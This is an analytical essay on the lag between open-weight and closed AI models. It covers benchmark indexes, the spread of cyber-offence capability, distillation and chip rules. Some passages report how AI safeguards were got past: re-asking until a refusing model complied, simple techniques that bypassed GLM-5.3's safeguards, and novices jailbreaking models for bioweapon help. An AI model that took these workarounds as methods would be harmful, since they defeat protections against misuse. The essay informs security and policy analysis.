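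The difference between safeguards that take minutes to bypass and safeguards that take many hours matters much more when the user is a novice seeking help with biological weapons. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet, so the help is worth denying them. Bypassing safeguards that take an expert 7 hours could take a novice weeks, if they succeeded at all, and a well-run provider would have that whole time to notice. With a downloaded model, the novice needs only a copy from which someone else has already removed the refusals.

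Neither reading fits professional researchers well when their purpose is ambiguous. Their requests resemble legitimate science, so they may not need a jailbreak, and more robust refusals would have little effect on them. Checking their identities could help, but the resellers' customers in these cases had hidden theirs.

Safeguards also affect only people who seek forbidden help from the hosted model. A company does not need a jailbreak to collect permitted answers and train its own model on them, and OpenAI's experiment suggests that such training can also improve the trained model's harmful skills.

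## Measurements of how far open-weight models trail closed ones

A hosted model's safeguards restrict a capability only until people can download another model that has it. Researchers measure this lag from the first closed model at a given level of performance to the first open-weight model at that level. Recent estimates range from about two months to ten, mainly because they use different criteria for deciding when two models are equally good.

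### Putting models on one scale

No single test works for long. Current models get nearly everything right on the tests of 2023, while the models of 2023 would fail almost all of today's hardest questions. Analysts therefore combine many tests into an index. Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison page from a company that tests AI models, describes its Progress Index as an estimate based on item response theory, a method that examiners developed for school tests. In a common version,

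p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where p is the model's expected score on a test, θ is the model's ability, b is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The analyst finds the values that best fit all the known results. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' results connect them.

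Epoch AI's Capabilities Index also combines many tests. Its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On this scale Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, scores 162.48, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scores 157.33. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The gap of 5.15 points therefore corresponds to

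5.15 / 14 = 0.37 years, or 4.4 months.

An earlier estimate from Epoch AI, of about 15 points a year, would make it 4.1 months.

Comparing release dates gives a similar lag. GPT-5.4 Pro, released on March 5, was the first closed model to score at least 157.33. Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27, 144 days (4.7 months) later. The two estimates agree this closely partly by luck, because the frontier rises in jumps and K3's score is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The lag would be 7.5 months if the true score is at the bottom of that interval, which OpenAI had matched by December 2025, and 3.1 months if it is at the top.

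### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, and the group at Brown University published its full-size replica six months later, in August. The public waited about two years to download a model the size of GPT-3. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, and within about 15 months Naver in South Korea and AI21 Labs in Israel had trained models at least as large, but neither published the weights. Meta released OPT-175B, which it had built to match GPT-3, in May 2022, but gave the full weights only to researchers who applied. The public could download a model of that size from July 2022, when an international research project released BLOOM.

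SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, calls Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in July 2023, the first open model that approached the frontier. It was still well short of the frontier, scoring about the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo on Epoch AI's index and 13 points below GPT-4. In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about a year.

The table uses Epoch AI's scores to show how long it took for an open-weight model to match or beat a given closed one.

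| Closed model | Release | First open-weight model to match it | Weights published | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 16 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 7 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 4 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 9 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 8 months |
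| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 8 months |

Ten closed models set a new record on the index between September 2024 and February 2026. On average, an open-weight model matched them after 6.8 months. Small changes in a score can change the date of a match. In Epoch AI's data from May, for example, GLM-5.1 scored just below GPT-5, which would make Kimi K2.6 the first open-weight model to match GPT-5, 13 days after GLM-5.1.

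These waits are longer than most published lags because analysts usually start from an open model's score and look back to the first closed model that reached it. Llama 3.1 405B was the first open model to match GPT-4, 16 months after GPT-4's release. But its own score was slightly higher, and a closed model had first reached that score only 33 days before Llama's release, since closed models had barely improved in the year after GPT-4. Looking back from the open model is the better way to measure how close the two groups of developers are, but the longer wait is more relevant to concerns about what a particular closed model can do.

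### Estimates since late 2025

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points on its index. In May 2026, it put the average for that year at four months and 8 points. To get the four-month figure, it took the best open-weight model available on each day from January 1 to May 28 and found the most recent date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better.

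The word "significantly" lowers the estimate. Epoch AI randomly resampled the test results many times, recalculated every score each time, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule is generous, since a model can meet it while scoring lower in most resamples. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. A gap of 8 points at 14 points a year also corresponds to nearly seven months, so six months seems the better summary of Epoch AI's data.

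For each open model, Raschka looked back to when a closed model had reached the same score on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic had reached the same score with Claude Fable 5.1. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. A lag keeps growing until someone publishes a better open model, so an estimate made on the day of a major release is close to the minimum. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when Amazon published it on December 1.

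Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. It uses data from METR, a research group that measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. For closed models, that length grows 1.74-fold in 4.4 months, so when the best closed model can manage a 12-hour task, the best open one can manage a task of about 7 hours. Mozilla advocates open models, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

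The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in cybersecurity by comparing open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks, giving each model five attempts. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as a model released five months earlier.

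AISI also tested the models on a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. It treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations.

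In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used a version of Epoch AI's index built from cybersecurity tests. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March and GPT-5.5 from April. The best closed models had scored 171 by October, though some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

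CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, similarly concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when Z.AI released it, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. CAISI did not express the gap in months.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. The table shows how far five open-weight models trailed closed ones, first by Epoch AI's scores and then by one of Artificial Analysis's two indexes. The figures in the second column come from Raschka for Llama 3.1, R1 and Kimi K3, and from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online chart, for the other two.

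| Open-weight model | Lag by Epoch AI's scores | Lag by an Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 33 days | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 105 days | About 300 days |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 34 days | 130 days |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 210 days | About 100 days |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 144 days | 95 days |

Epoch AI's index makes older open-weight models look closer to the frontier, and newer ones further from it, than the other index does. Neither index is clearly right. Llama 3.1 beat GPT-4o by 0.17 points on Epoch AI's index, far less than the margin of error. If it had lost by the same amount, its lag would have been 71 days on both indexes. A difference of a month or two between estimates therefore means very little.

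Developers can also aim their training at well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on eight private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, with results on nine public ones. Open models trailed by roughly 8 to 10 months on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on the public ones. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers may pursue public test scores more aggressively than closed developers do, and warns that its own estimate of the gap is therefore probably too low.

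The post has only about 110 data points and measures lag by when models passed chosen score thresholds. A commenter asked about DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose lag on one test could be five months or eight to nine, depending on which closed models count as its equals. According to the reply, some of the thresholds were judgement calls. The exact figures are uncertain, but the difference in lag between public and private tests is large enough to take seriously.

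Open-weight models may be even further behind on real work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, with about as much context as a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart report that closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and that open-weight models struggled even with those. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November, none of the six models met its standard for employees. An index score evidently misses much of what makes a model useful, though Epoch AI's staff do an unusual kind of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of about seven months on the organization's narrower visual reasoning test, which uses photos of IKEA furniture.

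Estimates also leave out unreleased models. They measure the lag from a closed model's public release, but its developer may have been using it for months by then, and Epoch AI can't score a model without enough public results. Anthropic, for instance, keeps its Mythos models from the general public. Raschka adds the same caution to his figures. Open-weight developers also have unreleased models, so the gap between the laboratories may not be larger than estimated. But the time between one company first having a capability and anyone being able to download it is longer than any of these lags.

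A few biases instead make the lead of closed models look larger than it is. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. The lag of open-weight models can also overstate how long a capability stays exclusive to one developer, because other closed developers usually catch up first. For example, Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index about six weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5.1.

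### Whether the lag is shrinking

The lag for general-purpose models is shorter than it was in 2023 and 2024, when the public waited 16 months for an open-weight model equal to GPT-4. The evidence conflicts on whether it has narrowed since January 2025. AISI found that the lag in cyber capabilities fell from 6–10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. The online chart based on Artificial Analysis's scores shows a fall from almost 10 months in December 2024 to 2–3.5 months. But Epoch AI's average rose from 3 months to 4, and the LessWrong post found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025.

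Raschka's figures show no steady trend either. The lag at release was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. These are only four releases, and the best open models come out at irregular intervals.

People who extrapolate the fall in the lag expect it to disappear. Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, did this in the blog post *Prediction*, forecasting that a frontier open model would appear on December 3, 2026. On that date, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind. Mozilla's figures can be extrapolated in a similar way. They show task length doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in under a year. It is easy to produce such forecasts from short runs of data, and the general indexes give little support for this one.

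Open models can also stay the same number of months behind closed ones while falling further behind in ability, so people who say the gap is steady and people who say it is growing can both be right. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a four-month lag behind them amounted to 2 points. At the current 14 points a year, the same lag amounts to almost 5. Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter, similarly argues that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open ones in "perpetual catch-up" in the market.

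### What defenders can do in a few months

Like Toner, AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. The lag applies separately to each new closed model, so defenders who keep up would have about half a year to prepare for each advance in hacking ability.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open-weight models had already made restrictions on the strongest hacking models pointless. The intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had just urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. That advice was sensible, but AISI's results count against Uren's conclusion. The best open model AISI tested matched closed models from November 2025 and February 2026, but the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen came later, in April, with Claude Mythos Preview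 and GPT-5.5. Restricting those two models was therefore still delaying wider access to their level of hacking ability in July.

Half a year may be plenty to fix a browser, but much too short for hospital equipment or factory controllers that their owners rarely update, and some of those machines will never get a fix. Defenders also have to find the flaws, check that the reports are genuine and write repairs that don't break anything. A closed model speeds up some of these steps more than others.

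Open-source developers often publish a security fix in their code before users receive the update, and attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested this on Firefox in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*. Using fixes that users had not yet received, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Once a downloadable model can do this, the months of warning matter less than the days between publishing a fix and installing it.

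An early sign of the strain came in autumn 2026 with "Black October", which *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes as a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures. The Wall Street Journal reported that the people who respond to such emergencies were overstretched. Lambert thinks the system is working, since the disclosures mean that people are finding flaws and trying to repair them. That is reasonable if the repairs reach users before attackers use the same flaws, but the number of disclosures doesn't show whether they do.

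Once open-weight models catch up, attackers also gain a cheaper tool. AISI calculated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model is weaker, but about 70 runs cost as much as one with Opus. The DeepSeek model occasionally refused a task, and AISI got around this by asking again a few times.

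Many people wait longer than these lags suggest, because they can't run the largest open models on their own machines. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. A well-funded group might therefore have its own copy of a capability after six months, and an amateur with a gaming computer after about twelve. Amateurs can get access sooner by renting open models from hosting companies, but they then depend on someone else's server, as with a closed API.

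None of these estimates measures how much models help with biological weapons, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other subjects. Defences such as vaccine stockpiles would take far longer than a few months to build.

### What a short lag doesn't reveal

A lag alone doesn't show how much distillation contributed to it, because the timing of releases also affects it. The lag looks shorter if a leading developer waits before releasing its model. Moonshot's eleven-day wait before publishing Kimi K3's weights lengthened the lag without changing the model.

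Moonshot's 95-day lag with Kimi K3 is not enough to show that it needed Claude, though other evidence makes it likely that it used Claude's outputs. By Raschka's measure, Meta was only 71 days behind with Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. That was before the campaigns that US agencies attribute to Chinese companies, which date from late 2024 at the earliest, and Meta had a frontier-sized budget of its own.

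Amazon's Ergo trailed closed models by about three months more than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did, even though Amazon has far more computing power. This could be because Moonshot had been learning from better models, but it could also be because Moonshot had better researchers or Amazon had put less effort into open-weight models.

A change in the lag after providers blocked distillation would be more informative. OpenAI said it had stopped the extraction campaign it partly attributed to Moonshot by July 28, 2026, the day after Moonshot published K3's weights. Moonshot's next major open release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind in November, down from 95 for K3. The lag should have grown if Moonshot depended heavily on new outputs from closed models and the blocks had worked. But Moonshot could still train on answers it had saved, and it may have found other accounts. The comparison also covers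 only one company and two releases, so it is weak evidence against heavy dependence on distillation.

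## Cases in which a capability spread with little or nothing to copy

Some capabilities have spread even though the leading developer hid the model's outputs or gave almost nobody access to them. If rivals reach such a capability about as soon as usual, distillation can't fully explain their progress.

A case in which a capability spread with little or nothing to copy can show that a rival managed without copying, but it cannot rule out that copying helped the rival elsewhere. The evidence is also weaker if the rival could buy part of the hidden output or copy a similar model from another company. Both problems arise in the two best-known cases.

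### o1 and DeepSeek's R1

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available model trained to write a long reasoning trace before answering. OpenAI hid the trace, partly for competitive reasons, and showed users a summary. DeepSeek offered a preview of its own reasoning model on November 20, 69 days after o1-preview's release, and published R1's weights on January 20, 2025, 130 days after the release. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, compared with 79.2% for the full o1, which OpenAI had released by then. On Epoch AI's broader index, open-weight models took seven months to match the full o1, about as long as usual.

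DeepSeek's paper on R1 explains the method with an experimental model, R1-Zero. DeepSeek started with V3-Base, a model that had been through pre-training only, and gave it mathematics, programming and similar problems with checkable answers. It supplied no worked solutions. A program rewarded each attempt for a correct answer and for putting the reasoning between the right tags. The model made several attempts at each problem, and DeepSeek compared each attempt's reward with the average for the group:

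advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less probable. DeepSeek published this method in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview.

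R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, although nobody had fine-tuned it on reasoning traces. It learned to write longer traces, check its work and start again because attempts that did so succeeded more often. Until December 2024, the only versions of o1 that OpenAI sold were o1-preview, which scored 44.6% on AIME, and o1-mini, which scored 63.6%. Those models' answers are an unlikely source for most of R1-Zero's gain, although a model trained on another model's answers can outperform it.

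R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand readable traces and repeated the reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to write about 600,000 reasoning examples, keeping only correct ones, and added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing. Finally, it fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set and ran another round of reinforcement learning.

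### What DeepSeek could have taken from OpenAI

In late January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek was responsible. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in autumn 2024. OpenAI didn't publish its evidence. Even if both reports are right, they don't explain the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model for most of 2024, solved only 9.3% of the AIME problems, so training on its outputs could hardly have enabled another model to solve 71%.

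In a revised version of the paper, which Nature published in September 2025, DeepSeek wrote that V3-Base had learned from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that the company had not deliberately added text from OpenAI's models in the last phase of pre-training. It conceded that some of the web pages contained many answers by those models, which might have taught V3-Base indirectly. It also told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. Outsiders can't inspect the data to check these claims.

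An experiment in the revised paper is better evidence than DeepSeek's denial. DeepSeek applied the R1-Zero method to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had published in August 2024, before anyone could have collected text from o1. The trained model solved 22.3% of the AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. It scored far below R1-Zero, as expected of a much smaller model, but it improved without a reasoning model to imitate. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the paper, told Nature that he couldn't be certain DeepSeek had used no OpenAI data, but he thought other groups' replications showed that the method was probably good enough without it.

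DeepSeek could still have copied something from o1, because anyone with access to o1-preview could save its final answers and the summaries of its reasoning. DeepSeek could have used the answers to check its own model's work, though contest problems usually come with published answers. It could also have put o1's text into the few thousand readable traces or the later fine-tuning set. If o1's text entered only at those stages, it could account for at most the 9 points by which R1 beat R1-Zero on AIME. It might have contributed more to R1's writing and general helpfulness, which R1-Zero's training didn't target. Rawat and colleagues' forensic test also ranked o1 high among R1's possible teachers, but the score was too extreme to interpret.

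DeepSeek did learn from OpenAI which kind of research was worth funding, and no limit on outputs could have prevented that. When OpenAI announced o1, it disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning and that scores kept rising with more training and more time to think. The announcement also included a few complete reasoning traces.

Hiding o1's reasoning traces soon gave less protection, because developers could get traces to train on from other models. DeepSeek's preview in November 2024 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in December both displayed their reasoning. Stanford's s1 was trained on a thousand traces from the Gemini model.

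### Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview much more tightly than OpenAI had restricted o1. *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7, offered the model to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic had no plans to make it generally available. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It had also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn ordinary user access into complete control of a machine. Anthropic expected that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

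Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 129 days later. It delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On September 29, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) warned that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is highly capable of building complete attacks on software by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

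The table gives the hacking scores from Z.AI's model page, *GLM-5.3*. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws, while the other two benchmarks test whether it can exploit them.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 40.0% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
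| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours (of 869) | 39 | 130 | 70 | 120 | 247 | 293 |

Z.AI's page labels the Mythos 5 column "Fable 5", but eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* attributes those scores to Mythos 5, which seems more likely because Fable 5's safeguards block much of this work.

GLM-5.3's first place on CyberGym means little because its lead over Mythos 5, about 11 of 1,507 tasks in a single run, could easily be chance. On the two exploitation tests, it did far better than GLM-5.2 but remained well behind Mythos 5.

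However, Mythos 5 is a later model than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic named in its warning, and Z.AI's page has no scores for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview can be compared indirectly through GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%. Epoch AI's cybersecurity index puts GLM-5.3 slightly below GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 is therefore probably close to Mythos Preview but somewhat weaker.

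It is probably further behind a newer version of Mythos Preview, which in AISI's tests completed the 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. That version was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulated attack. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in separate tests by the security firm Irregular. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though it trailed the leading models.

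Anthropic competes with Z.AI, and its warning makes its own restrictions look wise. But twelve days earlier, the US government's CAISI had also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. Anthropic's comparison is fair about the kind of attack GLM-5.3 can build, but it somewhat overstates GLM-5.3's ability if it means equal skill.

### Whether Z.AI had something to copy

Nothing suggests that Z.AI copied Mythos Preview itself. Anthropic reported no extraction attempts against its Mythos models, and no report connects Z.AI with the small group that had unauthorised access. But Z.AI could have learned from another model of similar skill. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out on April 30 that GPT-5.5 was comparable and, unlike Mythos, already generally available. Z.AI therefore had more than three months to learn from it before announcing GLM-5.3.

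Several observers think Z.AI distilled closed models. DIGIT reports that researchers at the company Graphistry found GLM-5.2's answers correlated unusually closely with those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which they considered consistent with distillation. The correlation is weak evidence by itself, because models that get most questions right will agree on most answers. Agreement on unusual mistakes would be more convincing. The blog post *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model* also calls heavy distillation from Claude Opus very likely. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2.

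Anthropic's records of Z.AI's attempts to collect hacking solutions, first from Claude Fable and then from a less guarded American model, are stronger evidence.

Nathan Lambert nevertheless argues in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* that distillation was not the major factor. Z.AI attributes all of the improvement over GLM-5.2 to more reinforcement learning, with more tasks, practice environments and computing power. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI needed more environments than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build them. Another agent checked that each task was solvable and then graded the model's work. Z.AI counted a grader's verdict only if the grader accepted a known correct solution and rejected unfinished work.

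Z.AI deliberately included tasks that rewarded finding security flaws, but it didn't expect the model's ability to exploit them to grow so fast. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the growth to the model's pursuit of whatever rewards were available.

Lambert writes that a company can't simply distil practice environments, the infrastructure to run them or the algorithms for combining them. This is convincing for infrastructure, because Claude's answers reveal little about it, but less so for environments, since Z.AI had Claude write some of the tasks and tests.

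Anthropic counted several times as many exchanges with Claude from Moonshot as from Z.AI, though over a longer period. Yet Z.AI's GLM-5.3 scored 22 points higher on ExploitBench than Moonshot's Kimi K3, a much larger model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also reports that K3 failed to run code of its choice on the target in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks when US and UK government testers evaluated it in July. The best proprietary models, with safeguards off, did so in an average of 20 tasks. Moonshot may have collected little material on hacking, but the comparison suggests that practice on the right tasks contributed more to this skill than the volume of copied text.

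An earlier Z.AI model, GLM-5.1, had already outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, the model from which critics believed Z.AI had distilled it. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, tested models on ten break-in scenarios based on unpublished flaws that Lebovic's team had found, including an account takeover at a large American bank. GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6 on these tests, though the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better than both. A model that beats its teacher on private tests probably gained some of its skill elsewhere, but ten scenarios are too few to show how much, and Z.AI may have used several teachers.

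GLM-5.3 is therefore poor evidence that a company can reach this level with nothing to copy. It is better evidence that withholding a model from the public doesn't keep its capabilities exclusive to one company. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, but OpenAI was selling a comparable model within weeks, and Z.AI published a nearly comparable one within five months.

Defenders used some of that time. Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before similarly capable models reached malicious actors. These discoveries help only if the repairs reached users.

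### How American laboratories catch up with one another

OpenAI must have begun work on GPT-5.5 before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, because training and testing a frontier model takes much longer than the roughly 16 days between the two. The companies reached a similar level of hacking skill in parallel. That would make sense if the skill came from general ability in programming and reasoning, as Anthropic said of Mythos Preview, since every leading laboratory was trying to improve that ability. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that every current frontier model had fully solved AISI's basic tasks since at least February.

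Anthropic's next restricted model, Mythos 5, also failed to keep its lead. It came out in June, and by June 23 OpenAI had updated its specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber, which outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

Earlier advances took longer to match. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic took almost a year to release a model at that level, Claude 3 Opus. After o1-preview, Google took 98 days to release a reasoning model and Anthropic took 165. Competitors' first reasoning models weren't always as good as o1, but they show how quickly the method spread to companies that could already train large models.

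Published research explains part of this spread. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI published work on rewarding individual steps of mathematical reasoning in 2023, more than a year before it released o1. Chinese developers also publish their methods. Z.AI's *GLM-5* (2026) describes a way to make reinforcement learning more efficient by having a model keep generating new attempts while a separate process trains on finished ones. Any laboratory can use that method without querying a GLM model.

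People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Several researchers who had worked on GPT-3 left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021, and in 2025 Meta hired researchers who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models. An employee who remembers which experiments failed can save a new employer from repeating them. California, where most of these companies are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. This knowledge doesn't spread through the API, so controls on the API don't contain it.

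Laboratories may also share suppliers. Lambert reports that American data companies now sell to Chinese developers, which may be buying many of the same practice environments as the American frontier laboratories. He says the market's size and effect are very uncertain.

Nobody has measured how much each of these routes contributes, and American companies sometimes copy too, as Elon Musk acknowledged about xAI. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are the clearest example of independent development, because they arrived in parallel and OpenAI had no time to copy. But the two companies have similar budgets, and in the simple model of falling costs, a follower with the same budget as the leader does not have to wait for costs to fall, since ln 1 is 0. Their speed is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a company with a tenth of the money or chips could catch up without copying.

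### Computing power as the rival explanation

A poorer company that still keeps up either uses its computing power unusually well or gets help from elsewhere, including from other companies' models. In a June Axios article, Pukar Hamal, founder of SecurityPal AI, said that China lacked the chips and data to develop a competitive frontier model. Two months later, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, compared with 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 63 for Claude Opus 5. Judging by benchmark scores, Hamal's claim was too strong.

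Lambert attributes much of the small gap to the timing of releases. He thinks Z.AI probably publishes a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months and probably have much better models internally. He also thinks Z.AI uses its computing power more efficiently and GLM-5.3 is narrower than its American rivals. It handles only text, for example, so Z.AI could concentrate its training on fewer skills.

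A new US rule may help separate the effects of computing power and copying. Since November 19, 2026, the government has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Overseas data centres had let Chinese laboratories use Nvidia chips without importing them. The Business Times reported that month, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and Moonshot has an interest in how damaging the rule appears.

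The forecast fits Moonshot's recent schedule, since it published Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and Kimi K3 in July. A longer interval would make the public lag longer even if each new model arrived as close to the frontier as the last. If releases come at regular intervals and the closed frontier advances steadily,

average lag = lag at release + half the interval between releases.

By Epoch AI's scores, Kimi K3 was 4.7 months behind at release. Moonshot's average lag would be 7.7 months with a major release every six months, or 10.7 months with one every twelve. Smaller updates such as Kimi K3.1 Pro would reduce both figures. The public would also wait less if another developer published a good model between Moonshot's releases.

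Slower progress at Moonshot would suggest that computing power had been important, but it wouldn't rule out a large role for distillation. American companies have been tightening their defences against distillation at the same time, so either those defences or the chip rule could be responsible. *Z.ai unveils GLM-5.2 trained with only Huawei chips without Nvidia* (Jinju Hong, DigitalToday) reports that Z.AI trained the model entirely on Huawei chips, which makes the company a rough comparison. The chip rule would be the more likely cause if only Moonshot slowed down, and the defences against distillation would be more likely if both companies did.

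The comparison is imperfect because Z.AI may also depend on rented foreign chips for some of its work. In February it appealed for help with a shortage of computing resources, according to Yicai's *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*.

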